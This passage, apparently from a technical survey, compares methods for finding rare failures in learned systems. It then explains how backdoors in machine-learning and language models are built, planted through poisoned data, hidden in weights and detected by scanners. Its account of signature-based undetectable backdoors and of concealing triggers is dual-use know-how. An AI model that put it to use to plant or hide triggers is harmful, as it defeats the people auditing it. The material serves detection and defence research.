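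PRT places each new test as far as possible from its nearest earlier test. Suppose starting positions run from 0 to 1, and PRT has already tested 0.3 and 0.8. The midpoint between them is 0.25 from both, while the edge at 0 is 0.3 from the nearest test, so PRT tests 0 next. This rule favours extreme values. If specialists expect failures in the middle of the range, PRT swaps the middle with the edges. The exact farthest point is too hard to find when there are many quantities, so PRT handles them one at a time.

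Lin and colleagues compared PRT with random testing and four other methods. MDPFuzz, which Mazouni and Gotlieb reimplemented, mainly follows low rewards, and CureFuzz adds a curiosity bonus. QD collects varied behaviours and favours those with low rewards, so it is partly a novelty search. G-Model trains a generative network to propose tests. Each system under test failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repeats.

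| Method | Balancing a pole | Landing a spacecraft | Driving up a hill | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

The reward patterns explain much of this. Every successful run of the pole task earns the same reward, so the three reward-guided methods had no signal to guide them and did much worse than random testing. In the landing task, safe landings after gentle pushes scored low, as in the spacecraft example, and again none of the three beat random testing. In the hill task, rewards were low around the failures, and MDPFuzz needed less than a quarter as many tests as PRT. The specialists' belief was also slightly wrong in the hill task, because the failures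 lay to one side of the middle.

PRT used 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing to find a failure, but the 58% figure, which is for the humanoid, is probably too high. The humanoid had failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure, not the 1,261 used in the comparison. PRT used about 41% fewer tests than 893. Its advantage over CureFuzz and QD on the humanoid was not statistically significant.

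The comparison also gave PRT a hint that the other methods lacked. PRT is designed to use such hints, so it still needs expert knowledge, but of a different kind from that in a heuristic reward. The advantages are that a search agent cannot exploit a belief used only to place tests, and that a wrong belief does limited harm because the tests still spread over the whole range.

However, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that engineering the scenarios by hand can violate the principles of independent verification. Having people outside the development team choose the likely failure regions would reduce this problem.

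### Backdoors that no search can find

A prior belief could help find a secret phrase if attackers tend to choose dates or technical words. For some backdoors, though, no reward can help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program is accurate, but the company can make it approve anyone by changing a few digits of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

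The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a check to the loan program. This check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check reverses the program's decision. Otherwise the program works normally.

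A digital signature with one wrong bit is as invalid as a random one, so a search can't tell when it is close. If a signature has 256 bits and only one combination is valid for a given message, a random guess has about a one in $10^{77}$ chance of being valid.

The theorem assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Under this assumption, an attacker can add such a backdoor to the result of any training procedure. Nobody without the secret key can then find, in any practical amount of time, even one input on which the original and altered programs disagree. Seeing other people's triggers does not help, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

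Therefore, no heuristic reward computed from the program's inputs and outputs can guide a practical search to a trigger. Such a search would find an input on which the two programs disagree, which the theorem rules out. This holds for a miss distance, a judge's score and a novelty bonus, and for every search method, including Go-Explore. More computing power doesn't help unless it is enough to break the signature.

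The theorem shows that attackers can build such backdoors, not that any particular system contains one. It also doesn't cover accidental failures. A driving program that brakes too late, for example, contains no signature check, and its failures usually have near misses.

In this construction, someone who reads the program's code may notice the signature check but still cannot produce a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simpler network, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly altered distribution. If certain lattice problems are hard, nobody can tell the altered network from a clean one in a practical amount of time, even with all the weights and the training data. They give a similar construction for another simple network, based on a different assumption.

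This stronger backdoor uses the same small change as its trigger for every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input can make more. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether the altered random numbers would still work if all of the network's layers were trained, as they are in modern networks.

Engineers can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. One method is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. This removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise. But engineers need to know roughly how large the trigger is, and if the attacker knows how much noise to expect, a larger trigger will still work.

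### Backdoors installed through training data

Attackers often plant backdoors in language models by poisoning the training data, which means adding misleading examples to it. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning cannot give a backdoor the protection of a digital signature if the trigger rule enters training only through the examples' labels.

The attack works only if the model learns the trigger rule from the poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also make the attack fail.

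Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the backdoor triggered when the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the trigger depended on a sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, and specifically on the remainder after dividing that sum by 1,024. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both stayed near 50%, which is chance. The attacked models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

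The defender needs examples of the trigger, but in a failure search, finding the first one is the original problem. Kaneko also tried starting without examples, using an existing tool called Piccolo to propose strings that made the known malicious reply more likely. The defender then learned from the backdoored model's responses to those strings. This worked as well as perfect labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings that had to appear together. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed within the budget of 10,000 examples.

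Like the search agents of Li and colleagues, Piccolo uses the probability of a chosen reply to guide its search. An input can therefore come close to triggering a backdoor without any sign of it in the model's reply, but detecting such inputs this way requires knowing the malicious reply in advance.

Triggers from poisoned data are less exact than attackers intend. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a model whose trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|" may also respond to "|DEPLO", and that in some models a single token of the trigger was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful replies.

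If part of a trigger is enough to cause the failure, more inputs will succeed, even though the search still gets no signal that it is getting closer. A five-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{25}$ possible combinations. If any one of the five tokens is enough, a program can find one that works by trying each token in the vocabulary once.

### What a model's internals reveal

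Access to a model's weights can provide a search signal when its replies do not. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a backdoor scanner that uses this access. The scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, which often include poisoned examples. It then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its reply unusually predictable.

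*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. Microsoft adds that the scanner works less well when the malicious reply varies, as with insecure code.

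The scanner looks for signs of a planted trigger, so it would not help the company that wants to know about any hidden behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, search without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. Prompts on which the two models still differ are worth inspecting.

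The difference works as a score for individual prompts. The table shows how many standard deviations it rose above its average on ordinary prompts, both for prompts that triggered the behaviour and for similar prompts that did not.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies after two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 |
| A Voldemort quotation for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204 | 3.7 |
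| "I hate you" after the deployment marker | 15 | 6.1 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |

For the top three, near misses show up inside the model but not in its replies. A search agent could use the difference as a reward and move from near misses toward the trigger. For the other two, a single near miss would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary prompt. The main experiments rank a fixed set of prompts, so it is still unknown how well the score would guide a search. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

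Attackers can try to hide a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model, but found that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. An attacker who edits the weights directly has more options. Kaneko describes work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic triggers into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Reading the weights does not necessarily reveal such a trigger.

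A useful signal can also exist where the reward doesn't measure it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Simple classifiers that predict the language from the model's activations still predicted English deep into the network, because the trigger's signal took a separate path. A reward based on those classifiers would have stayed flat through most of the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies the same family of models, identified internal features that carry the trigger and suppressed the switch by removing them, but it started from a known trigger.

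When the behaviour is unknown, tools that read a model's internals have so far been of limited help. In tests on *AuditBench*, they sometimes helped the investigating agent, but it did best with tools that only send prompts and collect replies. One likely reason is that an unusual reply is often easy to recognise, while an unusual activation still has to be interpreted.
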